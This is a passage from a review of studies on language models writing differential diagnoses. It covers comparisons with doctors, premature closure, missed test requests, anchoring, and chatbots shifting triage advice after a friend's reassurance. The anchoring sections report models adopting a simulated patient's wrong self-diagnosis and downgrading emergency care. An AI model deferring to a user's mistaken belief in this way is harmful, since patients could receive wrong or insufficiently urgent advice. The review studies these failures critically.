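The settings may also have lowered some models' scores. The researchers left off optional reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem before answering, so that they could compare the basic models. People who use these modes may get better answers. Models designed for reasoning still did better on the composite score, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.67 for the others.

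In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the family doctor Susana Manso García praises the study's design but notes that marking by medical students introduces some subjectivity. She adds that because the cases are public, the models may have seen them in training. That would have inflated their scores.

Even with partial credit, the differential was the models' weakest area. Their accuracy on it was about 21 percentage points lower than on the final diagnosis, after statistical adjustment for differences between questions. The models were better at naming a disease after the test results were available than at deciding which diseases were still possible beforehand. Doctors may find that harder too, but no doctors answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians.

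### Comparisons with doctors on real patients

In their emergency study, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two senior doctors, using the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. They cut off each record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency doctor saw them, and when they were admitted to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and the two doctors wrote a differential from the same text. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could almost never tell.

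| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures show how often the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The model's lead was largest at the first assessment, when the least information was available. Its list included the diagnosis for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the doctors. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the first doctor. This suggests that models can identify diagnoses well even before the data are complete.

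The study's two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and the scorers gave the same mark to only 54% of the lists. The doctors also worked from text alone, without examining the patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to write a second opinion, and nobody had to decide what to do with a patient. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the researchers did not examine which patients the model got wrong.

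*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, a study at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, had a similar result with less experienced doctors. It compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on the cases of 154 patients. DeepSeek-V3 named the main diagnosis correctly in 90.0% of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0%, and the doctors in 77.5%. All five models also scored higher than the doctors for the completeness of their differentials, which is closer to what Rao and colleagues wanted to know.

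In both hospitals, the models worked from notes someone else had written. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE that had to collect the history itself. One hundred patients with urgent but not emergency problems chatted with it by text up to five days before seeing a doctor. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's records. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%.

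Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the doctors' differentials as similar in quality. However, the doctors had received AMIE's conversation and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working alone. AMIE's suggestions might also have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. On the other hand, only the doctors could examine the patients.

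### Newer models

The most recent comparison with doctors, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), tested the medical chatbot Doctorina against four general models and eight doctors in Poland. Most of the named authors work for the company that makes Doctorina, which has a commercial interest in the results. The chatbots and doctors questioned simulated patients in 150 invented cases. The strict measure was whether the leading diagnosis matched the one in the answer key, and the looser one also accepted a match with the key's list of alternatives.

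| Who made the diagnosis | Strict measure | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 85.0% |

On the same 150 cases, the doctors scored below every model on the strict measure but above GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini on the looser one, so their ranking depends on which measure is reported. A single model's results can also vary between runs. When the researchers ran Doctorina a second time, its answers in 22 cases changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on the strict measure.

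Rare diseases are a harder test. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaBot, a system that searches the medical literature before it writes a differential. Running on GPT-5.4, CaBot was given the referral letters of 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. It named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 48.6%.

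That overstates what CaBot worked out on its own. For 46 of the patients, the "correct" answer was only the leading suggestion of the specialists who reviewed the records. Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named the disease or gene in 30.8%. That is still remarkable for patients who had already been investigated extensively, and a doctor could use such a list for ideas to test.

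Buckley and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 377 of the journal's cases, one event at a time. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases after the first event, and this figure had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth. The average position of the correct diagnosis on the list moved up by only 0.3 places between the first and last events.

### What this establishes

Models can write a differential when someone asks for one and describes the case well. In these studies, they usually included the correct diagnosis at least as often as the doctors they were compared with, including for real patients. The 80% failure rate does not contradict this, because it counts any imperfect answer as a failure. It also does not show that doctors write more complete lists. Models scored higher than unassisted doctors on completeness in both the study by McDuff and colleagues and the Hangzhou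 study.

The evidence is weaker for must-not-miss conditions, where an omission does the most harm. Brodeur and colleagues checked for them in 18 teaching cases, using only the information available when the patient first arrived. In the median case, the early version of o1 listed 92% of the dangerous conditions that experts had identified, but in a quarter of the cases it listed 62% or less. It did not do significantly better than doctors or the older GPT-4, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

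Scoring can account for how dangerous a mistake is. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests models on 900 cases that are either serious or benign, and deducts seven times as much for completely missing a serious case as for raising a false alarm. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. A model that does well on this kind of test would serve a patient with a sudden headache better than one that gets every harmless alternative right.

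## Answering before enough is known

A patient's first message to a chatbot rarely contains everything a doctor would want to know, so a model that answers it straight away risks premature closure. Rao and colleagues claimed that models do this but did not measure it. Other teams have now measured it in several ways.

Doctors also sometimes settle on a diagnosis before they know enough, a mistake called premature closure. *CLIMB* (2026), which tests how models diagnose patients with several conditions at once, cites a study by Graber and colleagues in which premature closure was the most common cognitive factor in diagnostic errors in internal medicine.

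Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure in models broadly, as giving an answer or specific advice when it would have been safer to ask a question, decline to answer or send the patient for care. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3, all of which now have successors. In one test, they removed the correct option from exam questions and counted how often a model chose a wrong one. In the other, they gave the models health questions, many of which left out important facts, and checked whether the models asked for those facts, qualified their answers or referred the patient.

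### Removing the correct answer

Two of the three researchers had already worked on a smaller test of this kind. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models scored 9 to 38 percentage points lower on these than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least, falling from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, from 81% to 43%.

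Bedi and colleagues see models' lower scores when "none of the above" is the correct answer as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But people also find these questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) cites a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. A 20-point drop therefore doesn't clearly show that a model reasons worse than a student.

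Handler and colleagues removed the correct option, without replacing it, from 250 questions in MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 245 in AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They mixed these with a similar number of unaltered questions and told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. The models chose a wrong answer to 55–81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53–82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

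These rates may be somewhat too high, because some of the new questions may still have had a defensible answer. In the earlier test, about a third of the altered questions dropped out after a clinician's check, presumably because many still had such an answer. The researchers do not describe a similar check here. But even if a third of the new questions had a defensible answer and the models always chose it, the average model would still have given a wrong answer to more than half of the rest.

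The researchers then added a safety prompt, an instruction to abstain unless the model was highly confident that an option was correct. It included the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The average rate of wrong answers fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets of questions. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also became less accurate on the unaltered questions. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by an average of only one percentage point.

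### Questions with missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from underspecified ones. An ambiguous question has more than one meaning, and a careful reader can see them all. An underspecified question has a clear meaning but leaves out facts needed to answer it. The person asking seldom knows which facts those are, so a chatbot has to detect that they are missing.

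Handler and colleagues selected 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with doctors' marking criteria. Of these, 181 lacked necessary details but looked harmless, and 180 lacked necessary details and were possibly urgent. Another 250 contained enough information for a direct answer, and the last 250 called for an answer that expressed doubt or asked for more detail.

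The table gives each model's rate of premature closure in both tests, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt.

| Model | MedQA, answer removed | AfriMed-QA, answer removed | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% | 21% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% | 25% → 19% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% | 24% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 34% → 28% |
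| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% | 45% → 38% |

The HealthBench averages obscure a large difference between urgent and harmless-looking questions. With the ordinary prompt, the models closed prematurely on 73–96% of the underspecified questions that looked harmless, but on only 5–36% of the urgent ones. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to obvious signs of danger but not to missing information. They add that many real patient questions are incomplete and seem harmless, the type on which the models did worst.

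The two rates measure different things, however. A model failed a harmless-looking question if it answered without asking for clarification. It failed an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care, so it could pass without asking anything. The rates show that these models were much better at referring patients than at asking them questions, but not that the models noticed missing facts more often in urgent situations.

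The ordinary prompt also encouraged direct answers by telling the model to respond as an experienced physician and give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". People using a chatbot at home do not usually give that instruction. But models also tend to answer incomplete questions outside medicine. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the subject from general knowledge and specialist questions, and five models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 34% of the time.

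The safety prompt for the HealthBench questions instructed models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to be open about uncertainty if they lacked the information for specific advice. It lowered the overall rate of premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points. The reduction was larger for some models on urgent questions. Grok 3's rate on those questions fell from 19.6% to 6.1%. The safety prompt did not make the models noticeably more evasive, since they asked for clarification or referred the patient in about 3.5% of cases with either prompt when a question contained enough information.

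The small overall effect is not surprising, because models could pass the harmless-looking test questions by asking questions of their own, and the safety prompt never told them to. A prompt that did might work better. On another 191 questions that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers, premature closure ranged from 59% to 91% with the ordinary prompt and stayed above 50% for every model with the safety prompt.

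AI judges marked all the written answers. The main results use marks from GPT-5.4, which was also one of the tested models and had the lowest rate on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7, another tested model, marked the answers separately. The two judges' agreement on premature closure was 0.685, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but both judges could still be wrong about what a doctor would consider safe. The exam questions did not need a judge, so this problem does not affect them.

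The same models did not do badly on both tests, which weakens Handler and colleagues' view that both results reflect one general tendency to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate on the exam questions and the second highest on HealthBench, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest on the exam questions and was in the middle on HealthBench. Five models are too few to settle the matter, but a test with the correct answer removed seems a poor guide to how a model will respond to a patient's question.

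### When the list itself comes too soon

In one of the harmless-looking questions, a patient described recurrent hand tremors but gave no clear cause or context. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 wrote a detailed differential, gave advice for the interim, then recommended a follow-up appointment. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes only briefly, advised the patient to have the tremor evaluated and explained when to seek emergency care. The detailed reply scored 0.08 on the doctors' criteria for that question, and the short one 0.75.

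The model listed possible causes of tremor without knowing the patient's age, what medicines they took, or whether their hands shook at rest or only when they used them. A list normally protects against premature closure by keeping other diagnoses open, but without such facts this one could be little more than a list of what causes tremor in people generally. A doctor would treat that as only the starting point of a differential, but the patient could easily mistake it for the result of an assessment.

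There is still a good case for giving the patient the list. They may wait weeks for an appointment, but if the list includes caffeine or a side effect of a medicine, they can look into that the same day. They can also tell the doctor more when they get there. Most people already know they can see a doctor about a tremor, so a reply that mainly tells them to do so adds little. In the experiment by Bhise and colleagues, parents reacted better to a doctor who named several possible conditions than to one who was only "not sure".

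The low score also reflects the criteria for a single question, and doctors might have valued the list more for a patient who could not easily get an appointment. According to Handler and colleagues' description, the better-scoring reply did not ask the patient anything either. A short list followed by two or three questions would probably have served this patient better than either reply. The patient would have had something to look into, and the model could have used the answers to correct the list.

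### When a missing fact makes no difference

Declining to answer can also harm patients, by delaying treatment or leading to unnecessary tests. Doctors often have enough information to decide even when some is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when the information is sufficient, using clinical scores, for which simple arithmetic gives the right answer.

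One of these, the CHADS₂ score, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count one point each, and an earlier stroke counts two. A total of 2 or more means a high risk. When facts are missing, the doctor can work out the lowest and highest totals that are still possible:

*the answer is settled if lowest total ≥ threshold, or highest total < threshold*

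A patient who has already had a stroke is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If the only known facts are that a patient is 60 and has high blood pressure, the score could be anything from 1 to 5, so the correct answer is that the risk cannot be determined.

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on cases based on 16 such scores, using only the scores each model could explain correctly. With all the facts, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When facts were missing but the rest settled the answer, they were right in 80–100% of cases. When the missing facts left the answer open, accuracy ranged from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers also examined 125 errors the models made when told to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact.

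Watanabe and colleagues then told the eight models to reason step by step and to answer "Unable to determine" when uncertain. All eight were more accurate on the open cases than with the plain prompt. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 also declined more of the settled cases, and Llama's accuracy on those fell from 81% to 62%. The other six models did at least as well on the settled cases as they had with the plain prompt. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably increases unnecessary refusals.

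They argue more convincingly that such instructions change how readily a model declines in general, not how well it recognises that a particular fact matters. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a model to delete key details from medical exam questions. They similarly found that, for most models, adding an explicit option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention more than deleting the details did.

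### When the facts arrive one at a time

Doctors usually learn the facts of a case gradually. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by dividing 1,035 written cases into pieces and revealing them in order to 11 models. The models first saw the question and the possible answers, and were told to wait until they had enough information before answering. Even so, they gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns.

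Med42-70B, a model with extra medical training, answered 99.9% of the questions before it had seen any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. In cases with nine turns, Claude gave its first answer after 6.5 turns on average, and 90% of these answers were correct, compared with 97% when it saw the whole case at once. GPT-5-mini first answered after 3.7 turns on average, and its accuracy was 80%, down from 96% when it saw the whole case at once.

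Laboratory results were particularly likely to trigger an answer. GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75% of the time when they appeared early in a case, compared with 14% when the same results appeared in the middle. Answering is sensible once a decisive result is available, but the early results also prompted wrong answers, especially for diseases that doctors do not usually diagnose from laboratory tests.

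When the question was held back until the end, most models were nearly as accurate as when they got the whole case at once. The better models also corrected many of their early mistakes as more facts arrived, and rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. These corrections can happen only if the conversation continues, and a patient who gets a plausible diagnosis from the first reply may have no reason to mention anything else.

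### Models that have to order the tests

In these experiments, the models received the facts whether or not they requested them. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made 32 models request the facts. A specialist in blood diseases wrote 20 difficult cases, most of them blood cancers. Each case had three rounds, covering the patient's arrival, the first tests on the ward, and the detailed genetic and laboratory work needed to choose a treatment. At each turn, the model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

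| Round | Average requests | Share of available information obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 7.5 | 57% |
| Ward | 4.2 | 57% |
| Detailed testing | 1.8 | 26% |

The models requested fewer items in the second round than in the first, but this mattered little because they still obtained the same share of what was available. In the last round, however, several models requested only one or two items before they answered. They did not request genetic results that doctors need to identify the exact type of cancer.

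Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, at 68%, and the average was 56%. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), but this may only be because more capable models are better at both requesting information and using it. All 32 models scored lowest on the differential diagnosis. The researchers caution that the differential is also the most subjective part to mark, and that the cases were much harder than most that a haematologist sees.

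How often the models stopped too early depends on what counts as stopping too early. Braitsch and colleagues call premature closure one of the dominant errors, along with anchoring and ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. But when another model checked 1,008 written records of the models' reasoning, it found any of the listed errors in only 8.8%. The list left out incomplete testing, which the researchers measured separately. The models therefore often missed available information even when the checker found no error in their reasoning.

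In one case, a 78-year-old man had a fever, a cough, worsening fatigue, breathlessness and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia, without requesting any tests or listing alternatives. The man had acute leukaemia, and a blood count would have shown leukaemia cells and a severe shortage of normal blood cells.

The model was partly right, because the man did have septic shock, and the AI evaluator considered its plan for treating the shock appropriate. The plan also included a blood count, so a hospital that followed it would probably have found the leukaemia soon. But the model could have ordered the count before making a diagnosis, and 22 of the 32 models recognised acute leukaemia in that round.

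Asking for more information does not always help. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 published cases into simulated consultations. Seven models started with one sentence about the patient and could ask up to 50 questions or request tests. Their accuracy was 25 to 37 percentage points lower when they had to gather the facts themselves than when they received the whole case. GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate model with the whole case, at 84%, but fell to third, at 47%, when it had to gather the facts.

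Consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a correct one. GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but Gemma was right in only 26% of cases. The researchers then gave every model the questions and results collected by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in the consultations. With that information, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 24% to 48%.

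No doctors took this test, so it is unclear how much accuracy they would have lost. Some loss was inevitable because the full case included results that pointed to the diagnosis, and a model had to know to ask for them. But some of the missing information was more basic. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), most models failed to collect the patient's past medical history more often than any other information.

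## Anchoring on the first finding or on the user's own guess

A chatbot can settle on the wrong explanation even when it has plenty of chances to ask for more information. Sometimes the first facts it receives point to one condition, and it keeps pursuing that condition. Other times the patient offers their own guess or repeats a friend's reassurance, and the chatbot agrees.

Anchoring on the first finding and anchoring on the user's guess are different problems. As Norman pointed out, the order of findings makes no difference under Bayes' theorem, so a model that changes its answer because of the order has made a mistake. A patient's guess, however, can be evidence. Someone who has had twenty migraines and recognises another is giving the doctor useful information, while a friend who thinks it is nothing serious usually adds very little. Doctors also struggle to give a suggestion the right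 weight, as Ly and colleagues found with the nurses' notes about US veterans.

### When one of two conditions opens the conversation

*CLIMB*, a benchmark from September 2026, gives each simulated patient between one and four conditions. One model plays the doctor and can ask 20 questions before choosing from a fixed list of conditions. Another plays the patient and answers from a written record. Across all patients, none of the six models named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews.

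To test for anchoring, the researchers created 195 patients who each had two equally serious conditions. They ran every interview twice. The patient's opening message described three findings from one condition the first time and three from the other the second time, and the rest of the record stayed the same. The results therefore cannot be due to one condition being easier to recognise.

| Final answer included | GPT-5.6 | Gemma 4 |
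|---|---|---|
| The opening condition | 65% | 58% |
| The other condition | 32% | 41% |
| Both | 17% | 24% |
| Only the opening condition | 47% | 33% |
| Only the other condition | 15% | 17% |
| Neither | 21% | 26% |

GPT-5.6 found the opening condition about twice as often as the other, even though its instructions said the patient might have more than one disease and that it should keep investigating after finding a likely diagnosis.

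Some gap is reasonable at the start, when the model has three findings from one condition and none specific to the other. Good questions should then narrow it. In a separate analysis of four other models, the researchers gave the conversation so far to a fresh copy of the model after each question and asked which diagnoses the evidence supported. The opening condition's lead over an equally serious one grew from 8 percentage points at the start to 16 when the model ended the interview. The fresh copy had made no earlier diagnosis that could bias it, so the models' choice of questions probably widened the gap. But this analysis used only 54 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 2 to 29 points.

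Asking more questions did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven questions. When the researchers made it continue to 20, it averaged 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. GPT-5.6 named the second condition in 51% of interviews when both conditions could cause the two symptoms in the opening message, compared with 37% when those symptoms pointed only to the first. It named both conditions in 32% and 27% of interviews, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

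### Whether models treat diagnoses as rivals

In the earlier headache example, the probabilities of all the causes added up to 100%, so haemorrhage could become more likely only if another cause became less likely. That makes sense when one condition explains the symptoms, but not when a patient has both influenza and an ear infection, because both probabilities should then approach 100%.

The *CLIMB* researchers suggest that models may treat diagnoses as rivals even in patients who have several. Suppose a model gives influenza a probability of 90%, which leaves 10% for everything else. New evidence then raises the ear infection to 40%. Influenza can now have at most 60%, so it loses at least 30 points although nothing has counted against it. In general:

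*smallest loss for the first diagnosis = new probability of the second − probability the first had left over*

Under the same assumption, asking more questions gains little, because once the model rates influenza as almost certain, there is hardly any uncertainty left to reduce.

A model that judged each condition separately would find influenza just as often whether or not the patient also had an ear infection. A test of this on respiratory conditions used 168 patients with one condition and 168 with two. When GPT-5.6 read the full record, it found the first condition in 86% of patients who had only that one and in 77% of those who also had a second. A simple statistical classifier that judges each condition separately found it in 96% and 93%. GPT-5.6's drop was about 5 points larger than the classifier's, which could be chance. When both used a smaller set of findings chosen by a decision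 tree, GPT-5.6's drop was 9 points larger, which is unlikely to be chance.

This is moderate support for the idea that the diagnoses compete. The experiment with shared symptoms adds no support, because the second condition would become more likely whether or not the two competed. GPT-5.6 named two or more conditions in 42% of its interviews with respiratory patients who had only one. This could still happen if diagnoses compete and none dominates, but we would not expect it from a model fixed on a single explanation. The researchers present their theory as a description of the pattern and do not claim that language models compute their answers this way.

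### First diagnoses that survive new test results

*CLIMB* cites Braitsch and colleagues for evidence that models show both anchoring and satisfaction of search. The researchers presented blood cancer cases over three rounds and compared each model's first diagnosis with its last. The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 of 630 comparisons. In 212 of those 323 (66%), the last diagnosis was not fully right either, which the researchers call pronounced anchoring.

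This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because the last round required a more exact answer than the first. Of the 307 diagnoses that were correct at first, 156 (51%) were no longer fully correct at the end. In one case, 26 of 29 models identified a bone marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia by the last, but lost full credit because they did not give the leukaemia's complete genetic classification. A model that updates its diagnosis as the disease progresses is not anchored in the usual sense. Braitsch and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the models anchored on a level of detail rather than on the wrong disease.

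By their own figures, wrong diagnoses persisted only about a third more often than correct ones (66% versus 49%), though they also say the rate was nearly double. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The evidence for satisfaction of search is even weaker because it comes from the AI check of the models' reasoning, which rarely found errors.

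Every model received the rounds in the same order, so this study cannot show whether a different order would have changed the diagnoses. The *CLIMB* interviews are better evidence on that point.

### When the patient supplies the diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested what happens when a patient is convinced of the wrong diagnosis. They used 1,273 cases from MedQA, the exam questions described in the previous section, and tested six models in three ways:

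- In the static test, the model read the case and chose one of four answers.
- In the ordinary consultation, it spoke for three rounds with a simulated patient who described the case fully and neutrally, then chose an answer.
- In the biased consultation, the patient believed one of the wrong answers. They emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the others, but did not leave them out.

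GPT-4o mini played all the patients. It also rated the wrong answers for each case, and the biased patient believed the most misleading one.

Each model's static accuracy was within 6 percentage points of its accuracy in ordinary consultations, so conversation alone made little difference. Accuracy changed a lot when the patients were biased. The table also includes o1-mini, a reasoning model tested for comparison.

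| Model | Ordinary consultation | Biased consultation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

With four options, random guessing would score 25%, so ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with biased patients. In 81% of its errors, it chose the patient's preferred diagnosis. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of the six main models, at 47%. Zuo and colleagues compare these rates with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong answers. That baseline is probably too low, because the patient always preferred the most tempting wrong answer, which a model might choose without encouragement.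 The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence, because it compares the same model on the same cases.

Real users ask leading questions too, but few are likely to hold to their belief throughout a conversation as these simulated patients did. The simulated patients also used technical phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the test may overstate the effect in many ordinary conversations. The test also cannot separate the effect of the guess from that of the one-sided description. Because the guesses were always wrong, a model that ignored every patient's opinion would have done well, although it might do worse with real patients, who are sometimes right.

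### Trying to correct for the patient's guess

Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the effect. Telling the models to look out for bias in the patient's account helped four of the six and made the other two slightly worse. Telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding lowered accuracy in four. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects before responding, which is close to asking for a differential, raised accuracy in all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. With this prompt, GPT-4o recovered about half the accuracy it had lost.

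The researchers also had o1-mini choose the final answer after another model had spoken to the patient. This greatly improved the weaker models' results. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in biased consultations, for example, rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. But o1-mini was right in 72.8% of biased consultations when GPT-4o spoke to the patient, compared with 85.1% when o1-mini did so itself.

Some of the damage therefore seems to happen during the interview. GPT-4o may have asked less useful questions, or o1-mini may have been influenced by GPT-4o's replies, which were part of the record. *CLIMB* also suggests that the interview matters, since the models it tested seemed to gather evidence that favoured the opening condition. A second model that checks only the final answer cannot recover information that the first model never asked for.

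### A friend's reassurance and ChatGPT Health

A suggestion can also change the disposition, the recommended action for the patient, which can range from self-care to calling an ambulance. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, half of which included either a falsely reassuring comment, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a falsely alarming one. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

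In half of the cases, doctors considered two neighbouring dispositions reasonable. For these, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without a comment (8 of 240) and 13.3% with one (32 of 240), so shifts were four times as common with a comment. The odds ratio was higher, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it compares odds instead of percentages and because the statistical model accounts for differences between the cases.

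According to the paper's abstract, the effect came from family or friends who minimised the symptoms, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. But the odds ratio combines reassurance with false alarms, so it does not show the effect of minimising comments alone. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and eight of the 40 happened without a comment. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. In the other half of the cases, which had only one correct disposition, comments had no significant effect.

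The study received more attention for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also said it designed the tool for ongoing conversations in which users can add context.

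The test format does matter. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency cases to six other models, without any comments from friends. With the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers reworded the cases in a patient's own language and let the models answer freely, 50% were not urgent enough. But all of those answers recommended prompt care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or the symptoms returned.

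The comments could still do harm. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 all 16 versions of each of two emergencies in the original format: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Claude sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight versions without a comment, but in only one of the eight with a comment. For asthma, it did so in five versions without a comment and two with one. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. The test was small, but Claude's shifts are more worrying than those in ChatGPT Health because these patients needed emergency care.

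A longer conversation might not help either. The chatbot can ask about danger signs, but the patient also has more chances to repeat the reassurance. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, the patients had three rounds of conversation, and most of the models still lost a lot of accuracy.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring

Reasoning models should have more opportunity to question a first impression before they answer. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's fast and reasoning modes on 193 questions from a UK exam for doctors. Each mode answered every question three times. Two reviewers then classified the errors without knowing which mode had made them.

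| | Fast mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Errors | 30 | 16 |
| Due to anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| Due to premature closure | 3 | 0 |

One anchoring error in 1,158 answers is too few to tell whether reasoning helps. The three cases of premature closure all came from the same question. The exam also gave the models little opportunity to anchor, because they received the whole question at once and no patient was trying to persuade them. On one question about the cause of a drug's side effect, the reasoning mode made almost the opposite error. It identified the correct mechanism, dismissed it as "too trivial" and chose a wrong answer in two of three attempts.

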